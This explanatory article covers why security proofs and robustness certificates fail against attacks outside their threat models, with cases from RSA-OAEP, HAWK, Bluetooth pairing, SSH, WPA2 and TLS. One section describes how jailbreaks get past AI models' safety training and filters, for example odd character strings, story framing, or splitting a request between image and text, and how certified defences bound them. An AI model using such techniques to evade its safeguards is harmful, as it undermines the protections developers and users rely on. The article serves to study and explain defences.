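# Security proofs and robustness certificates against attackers outside their threat model

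## What a security proof or certificate promises

A security proof is a mathematical argument that a system withstands every attack of a stated kind. Cryptographers write such proofs for encryption and signature schemes, and computer scientists write them for operating systems and other programs. The counterpart in machine learning is the robustness certificate, a proof that a neural network will give the same answer for every input in a stated set around a given input. Each depends on a threat model, which describes what an attacker can see, what they can change and what they want. The proof rules out only the attacks that fit this description, and attackers have repeatedly used other attacks to defeat systems whose proofs contained no mistake.

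The idea of proving a cryptographic scheme secure dates from the 1980s. Before then, according to *What Does Provable Security Mean for Cryptographic Schemes?*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, cryptographers considered a scheme secure until somebody broke it, by which time it might be too late. A proof could establish in advance that a scheme was secure, provided its author first defined exactly what "secure" meant.

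### The parts of a proof

Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, divide provable security into four components: a protocol description, definitions, assumptions and the proof itself. They had by then spent fifteen years criticising such proofs, so their list also identifies where these proofs go wrong.

The protocol description has to cover every phase, including how the parties choose parameters, generate keys and check what they receive. The definitions specify the attacker's goal, computing power and ways of interacting with honest users. The assumptions are unproved claims that the proof depends on, such as that nobody can factor large integers efficiently, or that a hash function (a function that scrambles data into a short fingerprint) behaves like an ideal random function. The proof shows that if the attacker could reach the goal, at least one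 of those assumptions would be false.

Most of the content of a security proof is in its definitions. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. A weak definition of security requires only that an attacker cannot recover a whole message from its encrypted form, the ciphertext, so a scheme that leaked half of every message could still satisfy it. Cryptographers now use a stronger definition based on a game. The attacker picks two messages of equal length, receives the encryption of one of them, chosen by a hidden coin flip b, and outputs a guess b̂. The attacker's advantage is |Pr[b̂ = b] − 1/2|, and the scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage.

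The game also has to specify what help the attacker gets. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can encrypt any message, as anyone with the public key can. In an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can also have any ciphertext except the target decrypted, both before and after seeing the target. This is partly realistic, because real receivers give away part of this information whenever their replies reveal whether a ciphertext was valid.

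Threat models often grant attackers more than any real attacker will have. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), for example, describes an attack on a shortened version of the standard cipher AES under a model in which the attacker obtains the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ texts of their choosing, a wholly impractical number. A theorem that proves security against such a strong attacker would also cover all weaker ones. It would not cover an attacker who measures how long encryption takes if the model leaves out timing.

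The proof is usually a reduction, which shows how to turn any efficient attacker that wins the game into an algorithm that solves a hard problem. The algorithm takes an instance of the problem, such as a number to factor, disguises it as a public key, runs the attacker against a simulated copy of the system, and converts the attacker's win into a solution. If the hard problem has no efficient solution, then no such attacker exists. The simulation is difficult because the algorithm has to answer the attacker's decryption requests convincingly without the private key. If the algorithm needs vastly more time than the attacker inside it, the theorem may guarantee nothing at the key sizes that people use. Koblitz and Menezes call this difference in running time a tightness gap.

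### Wrong proofs and false assumptions

A system with a security proof can fail because the proof is wrong, an assumption is false, or the attack lies outside the threat model.

The best-known wrong proof concerns OAEP, a method of padding a message with randomness before encrypting it with a function such as RSA. Bellare and Rogaway introduced it in 1994, and it became the industry standard for RSA encryption, partly because many people believed they had proved it secure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack. Shoup's *OAEP Reconsidered* showed that they had not. Their proof answers decryption requests by searching the hash values that the attacker has requested, since an attacker can hardly make a valid ciphertext without requesting them first. This works until the attacker receives the target ciphertext, which depends on hash values that the encrypting party computed and the attacker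 never requested. The proof fails to distinguish these values from the ones the attacker requested, so it establishes security only against an attacker who loses access to decryption once the target appears, which is a much less useful property.

Shoup also proved that a reduction that treats the attacker and the underlying function as black boxes cannot work for OAEP in general, which rules out the usual kind of repair. But proofs were still possible for RSA-OAEP specifically. Shoup sketched one for RSA with public exponent 3, using algebraic properties specific to RSA, and *RSA-OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, 2000) covered the other exponents. Both results treat the hash functions as ideal. For some years, an industry had relied on a bad argument for a conclusion that turned out, in Shoup's words, "essentially by accident", to be right.

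HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a private key. It was a candidate in the US standards institute NIST's competition for signatures that resist quantum computers. Its designers claimed several security properties beyond basic resistance to forgery, and cited published proofs. In *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, Dao (2026) broke three of those properties and traced the breaks to gaps in the proofs. One proof omitted a case, and three steps treated keys supplied by the attacker as though an honest user had generated them.

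The difficulty with HAWK's main claim, unforgeability, was different and lay in the assumptions. The scheme uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The private key is a set of vectors that generates the grid, and the public key records only their lengths and the angles between them. Recovering the private key from the public key is called the search module lattice isomorphism problem, or smLIP. Forging a signature without the private key would solve a related problem, omSVP, which is to find a genuinely new short vector of the grid, given many others.

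Bos, Bronchain and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *HAWK*, the scheme's specification, that the reduction to omSVP guaranteed little at their chosen key sizes. The omSVP instance in the theorem is easy to solve at those sizes, so the theorem does not rule out a successful forger. Larger keys would have avoided this, but the designers chose not to use them. They took the reduction as support for the general design and set the key sizes by studying the best attacks they knew.

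Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP with symplectic automorphisms* that omSVP as first stated was easy, because anyone can compute a certain symmetry of the lattice from the public key. The designers redefined the problem to exclude that symmetry. The result did not lead to an attack on HAWK, which shows that a scheme can remain unbroken even when one of its assumptions is false. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in a paper also titled *HAWK*, then proved that knowing any further symmetry would speed up key recovery enough to halve the scheme's bits of security. They took this as evidence that such symmetries are hard to find, but allowed that smLIP might instead be easier than people assumed.

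In July 2026, Straznickas and Weis gave an easier way to find such a symmetry from the public key in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview did most of the work over about 60 hours. By the designers' own method of counting, the number of logic gates needed to recover a key fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512, and from 2²⁸⁸ to at most 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. A heuristic estimate in the same paper puts the new figures near 2⁸¹ and 2¹⁴⁷, which come closest to matching the common summary that the attack "halves" HAWK's security. Straznickas and Weis also recovered real keys for HAWK-256, a small version the designers had released as a target, within a few hours on one server.

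This attack needs only the public key, which attackers have in any threat model for signatures, so it falls inside the model. smLIP turned out to be easier at HAWK's key sizes than had been believed, though the attack still takes exponential time. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's commentary, notes that doubling the keys could in theory repair the scheme, but efficiency was the whole reason to want HAWK. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records that the designers withdrew it. One of them, Léo Ducas, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that the design was less secure than hoped but that the underlying mathematics did not fail. That seems fair given the published numbers.

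### Attacks outside the model

An attack outside the threat model uses something the model left out, so it can break the system even though the theorem remains true. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines of code. Murray and colleagues wrote a 200,000-line proof that it enforces a policy on which information may flow where. Four years later, the Spectre attack showed that an attacker could infer secrets from small differences in execution time, which the proven properties did not cover.

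Where they can arise is easier to see once the different kinds of guarantee stand side by side. A cryptographic proof, a program verification and a robustness certificate all have the same logical form: for every attacker or input a in a set A, property P holds of object S, given assumptions H. In symbols,

H ⟹ for all a ∈ A, P(S, a).

| | Cryptographic proof | Program verification | Robustness certificate |
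|---|---|---|---|
| S, the object | a scheme, as its authors describe it | a program, as a formal model represents it | a classifier with fixed weights |
| A, the attackers or inputs | all attackers within a stated budget of time and queries | all inputs and calls that the model allows | all inputs in a stated set around one given input |
| P, the property | the attacker's advantage is negligible | the program obeys its specification | the classifier's answer does not change |
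| H, the assumptions | certain problems are hard; hash functions behave ideally | compiler and processor behave as modelled | the deployed network computes what the analysis assumes |

A robustness certificate is in one respect firmer than a cryptographic proof, because it doesn't rely on an unproven assumption that some problem is hard to solve. But an encryption theorem covers all messages, while a certificate covers only one input, such as a photograph, so the owner has to compute a new one for each photograph.

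Any of the theorem's four letters can fail to match reality. The system in use may differ from S, perhaps because the protocol was simplified to make the proof manageable. A real attacker may fall outside A by observing or altering something the definitions omit. Sometimes P holds but is the wrong property, as when a classifier's answer cannot change but was wrong to begin with.

H needs more care, because HAWK's false assumption belongs there too. Some entries under H are mathematical conjectures, which a mathematician can refute without attacking any system. Others describe the setting, such as that memory keeps what the program wrote to it or that the private key stays private. An attack that makes one of these assumptions about the setting false is outside the model, because the model treated it as fixed. The cases below cover S, then attackers outside A, then the hardware and software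 in H, and then neural networks, which raise the difficulties with A and P together.

Checking a proof by computer guards against mistakes in the reasoning but does not close any of these gaps. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* points out that even machine-checkable proofs are "highly sensitive to how you've formulated the theorem statement", and that judging the statement often takes a human expert.

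### Jailbreaks, safety filters and tested defences

Developers train AI models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or rules forbid. Some jailbreaks add a string of odd characters to a request, and others put the request inside a story. A multimodal model takes more than one kind of input, here mainly text and images, so an attacker can also place the jailbreak in a picture or divide it between picture and text. Many developers add a safety filter, a separate classifier that labels the model's inputs or outputs safe or unsafe. Filters are well suited to certificates because they output a single label, and it is possible to prove that a label will not change. Nobody has a comparable formula for "this reply will do no harm". The property P in a filter's certificate is therefore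 only indirectly related to what the filter's users want.

Many defences against jailbreaks are supported only by tests, in which a tester runs a collection of attacks and reports how many succeed. If 2 out of 1,000 succeed, that figure describes only those thousand attacks. Someone who studies the defence may design a new attack against it, called an adaptive attack, that succeeds far more often. A certified defence comes with a theorem that the label will stay the same for every input in the perturbation set (the set of changed inputs that the certificate covers), including inputs nobody has thought of yet. One common method, randomized smoothing, derives such a theorem from the classifier's answers on many noisy copies of the input.

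A new attack can invalidate evidence from tests, as happened with HAWK. Its key sizes were based on the best known attacks, and after experts had reviewed the scheme for two years, a better attack took 60 hours to find. A correct certificate rules out every attack within its perturbation set, including those nobody has found yet.

The certified defence is not necessarily the safer of the two, because its perturbation set may contain only inputs that differ from the original by a few characters or faint noise. A tester can try any input, including the stories and doctored pictures that real attackers use. Koblitz and Menezes describe a sensible approach in which the proof rules out certain attacks so that testers can concentrate on the others and on the assumptions. They also report Brian Snow's remark that attackers can read the theorem too, and learn from it which attacks not to waste their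 time on.

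## Proofs about a simpler protocol than the one in use

A theorem about a protocol applies to a written description of it, which is nearly always shorter than the standard engineers build from. Version 5.2 of the Bluetooth specification is more than 3,000 pages long, according to Fischlin and Sanina's *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite*. Nobody proves a theorem about all of it, so researchers model only the steps that seem to matter for security. An attacker can then use a step that they left out or described differently from the specification.

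### Bluetooth pairing

Two Bluetooth devices, such as a phone and a car, agree on a secret key by a procedure called pairing. The calculation uses points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs of numbers (x, y) that satisfy an equation

y² = x³ + ux + v

in arithmetic modulo a large prime. A fixed rule "adds" two points to give a third, and repeated addition amounts to multiplication, so that 3G means G + G + G. The starting point G is public. One device picks a secret number a and sends aG, and the other picks b and sends bG. Each multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number, so both arrive at abG, whose x-coordinate becomes their key. Nobody knows a practical way to compute abG from aG and bG alone.

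This protects the devices from someone who only listens. Someone who can alter the radio messages could substitute other points, so Bluetooth's Numeric Comparison mode has the owner check for substitution. The devices exchange random numbers, and each device hashes them together with the public points, shortens the result to six digits and displays it. The owner presses OK if the two displays match. The designers wanted an attacker in the middle to have only a one-in-a-million chance of success.

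In 2009, Lindell proved this mode secure in *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode*. His proof does not treat the hash function as ideal, so in that respect it assumes less than many similar proofs. Koblitz and Menezes report that he considered the result important partly because people had often found holes in unproven key-exchange protocols, sometimes many years after release.

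The proof treats the curve as an abstract group, whose elements can be added but have no coordinates. It therefore has to hash whole elements, so Lindell's six digits depend on the complete points aG and bG. Real devices hash only the x-coordinates. Each x-coordinate belongs to at most two points on the curve, (x, y) and (x, −y), so leaving out y looks harmless.

Nine years later, *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing*, by Biham and Neumann, described an attack that uses the missing y-coordinate. The attacker changes the y-coordinate of both public points to zero in transit and leaves x alone. The altered points lie on other curves, which differ from Bluetooth's in the value of v. The addition formulas never use v, so a device that does not check the curve equation carries on calculating as usual.

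A point with y = 0 behaves oddly. The negative of any point is its mirror image (x, −y), so a point Q with y = 0 is its own negative, and Q + Q gives the group's zero element. It follows that 3Q = Q, 4Q is zero again, and so on. A device that multiplies Q by an even secret number gets zero, and one that multiplies it by an odd number gets Q back. If x₁ and x₂ are the x-coordinates of aG and bG, there are four possible outcomes:

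| | b even | b odd |
|---|---|---|
| a even | both devices get zero | first device gets zero, second gets (x₁, 0) |
| a odd | first device gets (x₂, 0), second gets zero | first device gets (x₂, 0), second gets (x₁, 0) |

The devices share a key only in the top left cell. Each secret number is even half the time, so this happens with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%. The attacker then knows the key because it is zero. In the other cells the keys differ and the pairing fails. But the attacker can compute every value in the table, so an attacker who also intercepts the later messages can sometimes keep a separate known key with each device. Biham and Neumann calculate that this raises the success rate to 50%, 500,000 times the designers' target.

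The owner sees nothing wrong, because the six digits depend on x₁ and x₂, which have not changed. Lindell's theorem is true, and the protocol it describes would have detected the attack. In that protocol, the first device would hash the true aG with the altered bG, and the second would hash the altered aG with the true bG, so the displays would disagree except about once in a million attempts.

The proof was only partly at fault. Biham and Neumann could find no reason for leaving y out of the hash except a tiny saving in computation. The specification said that devices "should" protect themselves against invalid public keys and offered several ways to do so. Most manufacturers chose to replace their secret numbers regularly, which helps against an older attack that extracts a long-lived secret a little at a time, but not against this one. Another listed option, checking that each received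 point satisfies the curve equation, would have worked, but none of the implementations that Biham and Neumann tested did it.

CERT Coordination Center's *Bluetooth implementations may not sufficiently validate elliptic curve parameters* (2018) lists Apple, Google, Intel, Qualcomm and Broadcom among the affected companies. Nobody appears to have used the attack maliciously, according to *Validation of Elliptic Curve Parameters*, a notice from Bluetooth SIG, the industry body that maintains the standard. Bluetooth SIG changed the specification to require the check and added a test for it to product certification.

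This repair brings the real protocol closer to Lindell's model, because a device that checks the equation accepts only points on the curve. But the hash still omits y, and the mirror image (x, −y) of a point on the curve is also on the curve, so it passes the check. Bluetooth SIG later warned in a notice that an attacker can defeat Passkey Entry, a mode in which the user types in a six-digit number, by using a public key with the same x as the device's own key and the opposite y. The specification did not require devices to reject such keys until version 6.0.

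### Models with more of the curve in them

Other researchers simplified the curve as Lindell did. They had analysed Bluetooth pairing several times with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on protocols or proves there are none, and they too missed the problem. Cremers and Jackson explain in *Prime, Order Please!* (2019) that such programs represent the group abstractly and treat every received message as a proper group element. They wrote a more detailed model for a similar program, Tamarin, in which a point has two coordinates that may not match. Tamarin then found the Bluetooth attack automatically in about five minutes.

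They used the same model to test the repairs. Either checking the curve equation or hashing both coordinates stops the attack. Patching only one of the two devices does not stop it, although Biham and Neumann had said it would and the industry body's notice repeated the claim. The attacker can make the failed pairing look like a network error to the patched device, while the unpatched device accepts the attacker as its partner. This exposes no private conversation, because only one honest device is on the link, but the attacker may reach data or sensors on that device.

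Cremers and Jackson also examined Secure Scuttlebutt, a peer-to-peer messaging network in which only people who already know a user's public key should be able to connect. Its connection protocol had passed a Tamarin analysis in 2018 under the older model. Using Tamarin with the new model, Cremers and Jackson found that an attacker could connect without knowing the key by sending points that generate only a tiny group, much like the point Q above. They confirmed the attack against a real implementation. Only some versions of the software were vulnerable, because some of the underlying cryptographic libraries rejected such points. HACL, a formally verified library, accepted them.

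A proof can even encourage designers to remove a security check. Koblitz and Menezes describe how Krawczyk, in designing a variant of the key-agreement protocol MQV, dropped a step that validated public keys because his proof did not seem to require it. MQV included this step to prevent a known attack. Krawczyk's proof turned out to have flaws, and some versions of the new protocol were vulnerable to that attack.

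A more faithful model of Bluetooth has led to a weaker theorem. Fischlin and Sanina list other ways in which Lindell's description departs from the standard. He assumes that devices generate new secret numbers for every pairing, while the standard lets them reuse theirs. He also uses the public points to identify which two sessions belong together, so once devices reuse their points, his result no longer guarantees even that two matched sessions hold the same key. And he analysed Numeric Comparison on its own, while real devices support several modes. In one published attack, the victim's first device runs Numeric Comparison and the second runs Passkey Entry. The user types the digits shown on the first device into the second, which pairs both with the attacker.

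Such attacks make it impossible to prove that Bluetooth as a whole authenticates its users' devices. Fischlin and Sanina therefore prove that if no attacker interferes when two devices first pair, the keys for their later connections stay secret. They call this the best one can hope for. It is a much weaker guarantee than Lindell's, but it applies to a protocol closer to the one people use.

### SSH and the length of a packet

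Administrators use SSH, the Secure Shell protocol, to log in to remote computers. SSH splits the data into packets. Each packet starts with its length, followed by the data and padding, and the sender encrypts all of it together. The sender also attaches an authentication tag, a short value computed with a secret key, so that the receiver can detect any change.

Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, showed that SSH's existing scheme was insecure. They proposed small changes and proved that the modified versions kept data private and unaltered, even against chosen-ciphertext attacks. The proof had some practical influence. The IETF's *The Secure Shell (SSH) Transport Layer Encryption Modes* (2006), which added new encryption modes to the internet standard, cites it in its introduction.

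The receiver in the formal model takes in a complete packet and returns either the message or a rejection. A real receiver gets a stream of bytes without marked packet boundaries, so it has to decrypt the length field first, wait for that many bytes, and only then check the tag. The model does not cover this use of decrypted data before it has been verified.

Albrecht, Paterson and Watson exploited that gap in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (2009). Their attacker takes an encrypted block from the victim's traffic and sends it to the receiver as the start of a new packet. The receiver decrypts the block and reads its first 32 bits as a length. The attacker learns those 32 bits from how the receiver then behaves and how many bytes it accepts before it rejects the packet. In CBC mode, the default at the time, a simple calculation converts them into the corresponding bits of the original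 text.

The success rates follow from two checks in OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH program. First, OpenSSH refused any length above 2¹⁸ bytes. The decrypted length is effectively a random 32-bit number, so it passes this check with probability 2¹⁸/2³² = 2⁻¹⁴, or about 1 in 16,000. If it passes, the attacker learns 14 bits. OpenSSH also required the packet to fill a whole number of 16-byte blocks, which happens one time in 16. Both checks succeed with probability 2⁻¹⁸, or about 1 in 260,000, and then the attacker learns all 32 bits.

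These probabilities are less alarming than the word "recovery" may suggest. Anyone can guess 14 bits correctly with probability 2⁻¹⁴, but with the attack, the attacker also learns when the guess was right. The gain is larger for 32 bits, which a blind guess would get right with probability only 2⁻³². Each failed attempt breaks the connection, so the attacker needs a secret that the victim sends again every time, such as a password. Still, the 2002 definition of privacy does not allow an attacker to confirm even one bit.

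There was a brief dispute over whether the attack was new. In a public response, the OpenSSH developers complained that they had received no technical details, and judged the problem substantially similar to a weakness that Bellare and colleagues had described in 2002. But the earlier weakness came from the way SSH carried a value over from one packet to the next in CBC mode. Removing this carryover would not have prevented the new attack, because the receiver would still have acted on an unchecked length.

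In *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, Paterson and Watson (2010) wrote that the attacks "partially invalidate" the 2002 analysis. They built a model in which the receiver's behaviour depends on what it has decrypted so far, and used it to prove security for SSH in counter mode, where the cipher produces random-looking bits to combine with the text. In 2012, Boldyreva, Degabriele and colleagues published general security definitions for encryption whose ciphertexts arrive in fragments.

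Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues scanned the internet in late 2015 and found 130,980 OpenSSH servers still vulnerable to the 2009 attack (*A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*). About 20,000 more had a countermeasure installed, but a new attack bypassed it.

The Terrapin attack, which Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk published in December 2023, exploits a different omission in the proofs. In SSH, each side keeps its own count of the messages, which is not sent with them, so that the receiver notices if one goes missing. Proofs about the encrypted channel generally start when encryption begins, with both counters in agreement. But SSH starts counting during the unencrypted handshake and does not reset the counters when encryption begins.

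An attacker can therefore insert a meaningless message into the handshake, which puts the client's counter one ahead. If the attacker then deletes the server's first encrypted message, the counters match again, and in some encryption modes neither side detects the deletion. More than 70% of the servers in the researchers' scan supported such a mode. The attack does limited damage because the attacker can remove messages only from the beginning of the encrypted traffic and cannot read or forge anything. The most useful message to remove is one in which the server announces optional features, some of which are protective. The fix resets the counters when encryption begins and forbids unexpected messages during the handshake, but it works only if both sides have it.

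### WPA2 and the key installed twice

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh session key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved that only the phone and the access point learn this key, and that each can be sure of the other's identity. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens broke WPA2's encryption with an attack that doesn't reveal the key or contradict either claim.

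The proof covers how the two sides agree on the key but says nothing about when they start to use it. Installing a key means loading it into the part of the device that encrypts packets and setting a packet counter to its starting value. For every packet, the device computes a keystream, a string of random-looking bits, from the key and the counter, and combines it with the message by the operation ⊕, which flips a bit of the message wherever the keystream has a 1. No counter value may occur twice under the same key. If two messages m₁ and m₂ share a keystream, their encrypted forms c₁ and c₂ satisfy

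c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂,

so anyone who knows or can guess one message can work out the other.

When the phone receives the third handshake message, it sends the fourth and then installs the key. Radio links lose messages, so the standard makes the access point repeat the third message if no reply arrives. When the phone receives the repeated message, it reinstalls the same key and resets its counter. An attacker who holds back the phone's replies can cause this at will.

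In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Vanhoef and Piessens reported that every Wi-Fi device they tested was vulnerable to some variant of the attack. With the most common cipher, an attacker could decrypt and replay packets, and with two others could also forge them. Phones running Android 6.0 were the most vulnerable because their software erased the key from memory after first installing it, so the second installation loaded an all-zero key. Windows and Apple's iOS escaped the main variant because they ignored the repeated message, contrary to the standard.

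The obvious fix is for a device to refuse to reinstall a key it is already using. This was hard to specify, and in 2018 the same two researchers showed how to bypass the standard's official countermeasure in some situations. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) then modelled repeated messages, key installation and packet counters in Tamarin. The model reproduces the attacks on the original protocol, and Tamarin proves that the countermeasures prevent them.

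It was reasonable for the 2005 proof to leave out key installation. A model that included every internal action of a phone would have been far beyond the methods of the time, and nothing in the handshake itself suggested that this action mattered more than others. The handshake and the encryption were each sound by cryptographers' definitions. However, the encryption proof assumes that counter values never repeat, and the definition of a secure handshake did not require the handshake proof to guarantee this.

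### A signature that fits someone else's key

In the cases so far, the proofs used too simple a description of the protocol. A proof can also use an accurate description but a definition of security that omits something users need. The standard definition for digital signatures is unforgeability. The attacker receives Alice's public key and her signatures on any messages the attacker chooses, and wins by producing a valid signature on a new message under her key. This definition covers only Alice's key, so it doesn't rule out an attacker taking one of her existing signatures and creating a new key pair under which that signature is valid.

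The attacker can do this for several common schemes, using a technique called duplicate-signature key selection, which Blake-Wilson and Menezes described in 1999. In RSA, a signature on a message m is a number s that satisfies sᵉ ≡ h(m) modulo N, where h is a hash function and N and e form the public key. Finding such an s is hard when N and e are fixed, but it is much easier for an attacker to choose N and e to fit an existing s. This is not a forgery, since nobody has signed anything new in Alice's name.

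This seemed a curiosity for years, until Andrew Ayer found in August 2015 that it broke a draft of the protocol for Let's Encrypt, a service that issues free certificates to websites. A certificate is the service's statement that a public key belongs to a particular domain, so the service must check that applicants control the domains they name. In the draft, the service sent the applicant a random token. The applicant signed the token and published the signature in the domain's public records, where the service looked it up and verified it with the applicant's public key.

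The designers took a valid signature in the domain's records as evidence that the applicant had put it there. Ayer's attacker applies for a certificate for somebody else's domain, where the owner's signature is still publicly visible in the records, and receives a new token. The attacker then constructs a key pair under which the owner's old signature is valid for that token. The service would have issued the certificate to the attacker, who had no access to the domain but could have used the certificate to impersonate the website.

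Let's Encrypt was about a month from issuing its first certificate, and its developers changed the protocol before then. Applicants now publish the token together with a hash of their public key. To reuse the owner's entry, an attacker would need a different key with the same hash, which cryptographers have good reason to think is hard to find.

The signature scheme had met its security definition throughout, and a reader of the proof could have seen that the definition did not cover other keys. Cryptographers have since defined stronger properties that rule out such substitutions. The properties of HAWK that Dao broke in 2026 are among them.

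## Attackers who observe what the model hides

In most definitions of secure encryption, the receiver answers every invalid ciphertext with the same symbol, ⊥, which means "rejected". Many proofs depend on this. If an attacker cannot construct a new ciphertext that the receiver would accept, everything the attacker sends produces ⊥. The attacker could have predicted these replies, so they reveal nothing.

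A real receiver can reject a ciphertext for several reasons, and its error message or response time may depend on which one applied. An attacker can then learn something from each rejection, even if the receiver never accepts a forgery. A side channel leaks information through timing, error messages, power use or other physical behaviour. In 2001, soon after cryptographers had repaired the proof for RSA-OAEP, Manger used a side channel to attack a version of that scheme. According to Koblitz and Menezes, his attack used the wording of error messages or the time that decryption took to fail.

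### TLS and its padding

TLS, or Transport Layer Security, encrypts the traffic between browsers and websites. In its older versions, the sender usually computed an authentication tag for the message, appended it, added padding to fill a whole number of blocks, and encrypted everything in CBC mode. In this mode, the sender combines each block of text xᵢ with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it, so the receiver recovers it as

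xᵢ = D(cᵢ) ⊕ cᵢ₋₁,

where D is the cipher's decryption function. The padding consists of p + 1 bytes that all have the value p, such as 00, 01 01 or 02 02 02. The tag does not cover it.

*The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications* (Krawczyk, 2001) showed that adding the tag before encrypting is not safe in general. Its counterexample is an artificial cipher that hides messages perfectly from an eavesdropper. The cipher writes each 0 as 00 and each 1 as either 01 or 10, then combines the result with a random keystream. An attacker can flip both bits of one pair in transit. If the pair was 01, it becomes 10, which still means 1, so the tag is still correct. If it was 00, it becomes 11, which is invalid. The attacker therefore learns the hidden bit from whether the receiver rejects the message. Krawczyk remarked that many applications return an error message when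 they reject a message this way, and that messages are commonly encoded before encryption, for example by padding.

He also proved that the same order is secure with CBC mode, but under conditions that TLS did not meet. His theorem assumes that the message fills whole blocks, that the tag fills exactly one, and that the sender picks a random starting value each time. It also assumes that there is no padding and that an invalid ciphertext produces only ⊥. In TLS, a typical tag was 20 bytes long and a block was 16, so padding was unavoidable. TLS 1.0 also reused the last block of each ciphertext as the next starting value, which the BEAST attack exploited in 2011. Krawczyk nevertheless wrote in his abstract that current implementations of SSL, the predecessor of TLS, were "safe" with these modes.

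In 2002, Vaudenay showed that an attacker can decrypt CBC ciphertexts using only padding errors. Changing the previous ciphertext block, cᵢ₋₁, changes the decrypted block xᵢ in a known way. The attacker can therefore guess the last bytes of xᵢ and check the guess by seeing whether the changed block ends in valid padding. Repeating this recovers the block one byte at a time. A random 8-byte block takes 1,028 guesses on average, although there are 2⁶⁴ possible blocks.

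OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS library, skipped the tag check when the padding was wrong, so it replied sooner to bad padding than to a bad tag. TLS had seemed immune because it encrypts its error messages and ends the session after a single error. OpenSSL had also begun sending the same message for both errors in December 2001, according to its own notes, but the difference in timing remained.

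Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues, in *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel* (2003), measured the difference on a local network. Replies took about 21.6 milliseconds after a padding error and 23.6 after a tag error. Individual times varied by nearly as much as this difference, so they repeated the measurements. They got round the broken sessions by targeting a secret that the victim sends in every session. Microsoft's email program Outlook Express sent the user's password again for every mail folder each time it checked for messages. If the password was one of 712,786 eight-letter entries in a dictionary, 166 sessions gave the attacker an even chance of finding it. This would take about half an hour with five folders if the program checked every minute. The researchers had to make the server refuse Outlook's preferred cipher, which did not use CBC.

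Canvel and colleagues argued that the protocol itself was at fault, not just its implementations, because it left so much room for mistakes. They recommended padding the message first and then computing the tag over the padded message. OpenSSL's developers made a smaller change that has the receiver check a tag even after finding bad padding.

The internet standard took the same approach. *The TLS Protocol* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2006), which specifies version 1.1, advises a receiver that finds bad padding to check the tag as if there were no padding. It acknowledges that this leaves a small timing difference, which is "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable". The standard was also inconsistent about error messages. One passage still allowed a separate alert for bad padding, according to an entry in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* that was reported a month after publication and confirmed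 in 2009.

### A proof that stated its condition

In *Tag Size Does Matter*, published ten years after Krawczyk's proof, Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton analysed the construction TLS actually used, including its padding. They noted that Krawczyk's variant "does not arise in TLS". Their definition of security also covers message length, which TLS lets senders disguise with extra padding.

The result depends on sizes. Let m be the length of the message in bits, τ the length of the tag and n the length of a block. If

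m + τ > n − 8,

then the message, the tag and one byte of padding do not fit into a single block, and the scheme is secure. If they do fit and the sender adds extra padding, an attacker can tell an encrypted "YES" from an encrypted "NO". Standard TLS 1.2 had tags of at least 160 bits and blocks of at most 128, so it was always on the safe side. But an official extension allowed 80-bit tags. "YES" takes 24 bits, and 80 + 24 + 8 = 112, which fits into a 128-bit block.

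Paterson and colleagues' proof also assumes "uniform error reporting", which means an attacker cannot tell from the reply or its timing why a decryption failed. They wrote that the positive results "don't necessarily apply when non-uniform error reporting is in effect".

In 2013 Paterson himself helped to show that real software did not meet this condition. AlFardan and Paterson, in *Lucky Thirteen*, measured the small timing difference that the standard had dismissed. To check a tag, the receiver hashes the message together with 13 bytes of header. The hash function works through its input in chunks of 64 bytes and adds at least 9 bytes of its own, so 55 bytes fit into one chunk and 56 need two. For 64 bytes of decrypted text with a 20-byte tag, the receiver's work depends on the padding:

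| End of the decrypted text | Message bytes left | With the header | Chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| two or more bytes of correct padding | at most 42 | at most 55 | 1 |
| one byte of correct padding | 43 | 56 | 2 |
| incorrect padding | 44 | 57 | 2 |

The extra chunk takes a few hundred clock cycles. An attacker on the same local network can detect this delay by averaging over many attempts, and then proceed much as in the older padding attacks.

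The basic attack on OpenSSL needs about 2²³ (8 million) sessions to recover one block. AlFardan and Paterson estimated that an attacker who used malicious code in the victim's browser to open the sessions would need about 2¹³ (8,000) for each byte of a login cookie. DTLS, a relative of TLS for voice calls and games, was much weaker because it can continue after an error, so even a remote attacker could work within one session. In a Q&A about the attack, they judged that the attack in its current form posed no significant danger to ordinary TLS users.

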